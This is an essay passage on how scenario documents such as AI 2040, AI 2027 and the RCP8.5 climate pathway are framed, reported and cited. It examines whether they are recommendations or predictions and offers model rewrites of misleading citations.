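AI Futures Project tried to prevent *AI 2040* from being misread as *AI 2027* had been. The introduction says in bold type that Plan A is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", and adds that it is not the authors' best guess about the future. The launch post explains both halves of the title. "Plan A" means that this is what the authors think should happen, and 2040 is the year to which a deal delays superintelligence in the scenario, from 2030.

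AI 2040 contains forecasts as well as recommendations. Its authors don't expect governments to carry out the plan, but they say the effects they depict after it is carried out "are predictions". They also predict that AI companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years. The website's short description for search engines and social media calls the work "A detailed forecast and recommendation", and a later copy of the site has the same wording.

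AI 2040 therefore both recommends the deal and forecasts what would follow if governments made it. Climate scientists would call this forecast a projection. If there is no deal, the projection remains untested, and the absence of superintelligence or of a deal in 2029 should not count as a failed prediction.

Combining the two makes the story harder to interpret. Readers can't always tell whether a detail is there because the authors want it, because they expect it, or because the plot needed it. For example, 2040 could be the year the authors thought best for superintelligence to arrive, or the latest they thought governments could delay it. The website has long supplements on the plan's assumptions and alternatives, but marks in the margin distinguishing what the authors recommend from what they expect would help people who read only the story.

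Most of the larger outlets described AI 2040 correctly. Axios called it a "prescription" and a "proposal", and Lawfare called it a policy recommendation. Semafor's *View* said the group was advocating a temporary pause, whereas AI 2027 had been a "gloomy prediction" of what would happen if progress continued unchecked. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that AI 2040 "isn't another prediction" but a wish list.

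Two smaller publications treated the work as a forecast despite its label. Twyman wrote that "the forecast has changed" from 2027 to 2040, "a grand total change of thirteen years". But superintelligence arrives in 2040 only because governments delay it, so the fair comparison is between 2027 and 2030. Twyman understood that the good outcome depended on wise choices by leaders, but he left out that condition when he compared the dates. F-NEWS's *AI 2040*, a German article, repeated that the authors were not making a prediction, but then found the work unconvincing as a forecast because too many conditions have to hold at once. That is a good reason to doubt that the plan will happen, but the authors doubt it too.

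The label seems to have worked better than the one on AI 2027, probably because it is in the title and the first few paragraphs. The evidence is weak, however, because it comes from a handful of articles, and Axios, Semafor and Lawfare had all interviewed Kokotajlo, who could explain the difference himself.

Readers would also want to know how likely the authors think the plan is. The launch post calls it only "plausible enough to aim for". Timewell (2026), a company that writes about AI for Japanese executives, reports that the authors' estimates range from 3% to 15%, and that they consider one of the alternatives, Plan D, the most likely path, at 25% to 50%. Those figures belong next to the sentence about recommendation and prediction. They need a date, since Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

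### Who is responsible for what

Authors are responsible for a scenario's title, first paragraph and short description, because nobody else can change them. Other people can write a more persuasive version of AI 2027, but they can't rename the original. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the team would probably annoy a lot of people "due to clumsy framing", and hoped that more savvy people would take inspiration from it and write a more compelling plan.

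Researchers who reuse a scenario have the most space to explain it and the best access to the original description. They should say in the abstract why they chose it and whether their conclusion depends on its being likely. For a study of ice sheets, this could be as short as "we use RCP8.5 because its strong warming makes the response easier to detect". I think these researchers are mostly responsible for the misuse of RCP8.5. Its creators could have been clearer, but anyone writing about a policy's economic benefits should have checked what the baseline assumed.

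When journalists drop qualifications, they mostly do so in headlines. In January 2026, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on the *Guardian*'s, explained that 2027 had been the AI 2027 team's "most likely" estimate and that some members had expected later dates, but its headline said only that the end was coming later and that AI would no longer destroy the world soon. The Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026) handled the same news better in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. He put the new model's dates of 2031 and 2034 in a headline ending with a question mark, and explained that they were representative values from a probability model and did not mean that anything was certain to happen in a particular month.

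Officials should say how they used a scenario in a decision, as members of the Dutch parliament asked their ministers to do. "We used the High scenario to check that the barrier would hold" and "we expect the High scenario" justify very different budgets. Officials also have more power than the others to correct the misreading of scenarios as predictions, because researchers often choose the scenarios that governments ask for. A ministry that funds a study can require a realistic baseline alongside the severe case.

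Anyone who states a scenario's result without its condition is responsible for the omission, even if they copied the sentence from someone else. But authors can often predict which condition people will drop, and they share the responsibility if they put it where readers can easily miss it. This applies more to AI 2027 than to RCP8.5, because AI 2027's authors put a year in the title that most of them thought was too early.

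### Rewriting two citations

**"Under business as usual the world will warm by more than 4 °C."** This sentence has no source or date, and "business as usual" could refer to several futures. If it comes from a study that used RCP8.5, an accurate version would be:

RCP8.5, a pathway published in 2011, assumes no climate policy and a very large growth in coal use. Hausfather calculated in September 2026 that the world would warm by about 4.9 °C by 2100 (5–95% range: 3.7 to 6.5 °C) if emissions followed this pathway. Its designers did not assign it a probability. In April 2026, the designers of the next set of scenarios judged it implausible that emissions would be as high as in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5.

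A writer who wants to say where existing policies lead needs a different scenario, because adding caveats to RCP8.5 will not turn it into one:

> If countries keep their 2025 climate policies and add no new ones, the world will warm by about 2.9 °C by 2100 (5–95% range: 2.2 to 3.9 °C), with about a 3% chance of reaching 4 °C. Hausfather calculated these figures in September 2026 from ScenarioMIP's Medium scenario, the current benchmark for existing policies. The scenario's designers gave it no probability and do not consider it the "most likely" future. The figures come from a simple climate model, and more complete models may give different results.

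In the second version, 3% is the chance of 4 °C if policies stay the same, and nobody has assigned a probability to policies staying the same. Omitting either point could lead readers to treat 3% as the overall chance.

**"Experts predict superintelligence in 2027"** is misleading because "experts" suggests a whole profession rather than one team, and "predict" blurs the difference between the most likely year and the median. The date is also slightly doubtful. Superintelligence exists by December 2027 in the race ending, but Alexander's launch post for Astral Codex Ten summarised the forecast as reaching it by early 2028.

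The current standing is harder to state, because forecasters disagree about evidence from different companies. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%, according to the passage that thezvi quotes. They relied heavily on METR's report about Anthropic. Anthropic redacted the report's analysis of various bottlenecks, as thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes, so outsiders can't fully check it. On the other side, Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work inside OpenAI and Google shows much slower progress than AI 2027 projected. He uses little or no data from Anthropic because it has not released comparable detail. Both could be right about the companies they studied. A fair citation would therefore be:

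Five authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes AI surpassing people at every intellectual task by the end of 2027 if companies keep racing. The authors called 2027 their most likely year for human-level AI, but two of them had median forecasts of 2028 and 2031, and a third's description implied about a 20% chance of progress at least as fast as in the scenario. In November 2026 the project's forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, assuming nobody substantially slows its development. Other analysts think progress is much slower.

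These versions are too long for newspaper headlines, but a headline can still include the most important qualifications. "World would warm about 2.9 °C by 2100 if 2025 climate policies continue" includes the condition. "Forecasters give 35–65% chance of AI automating office work before 2028 if nobody slows it" includes both the condition and the likelihood. The source, the date and the disagreement can go in the first paragraph.
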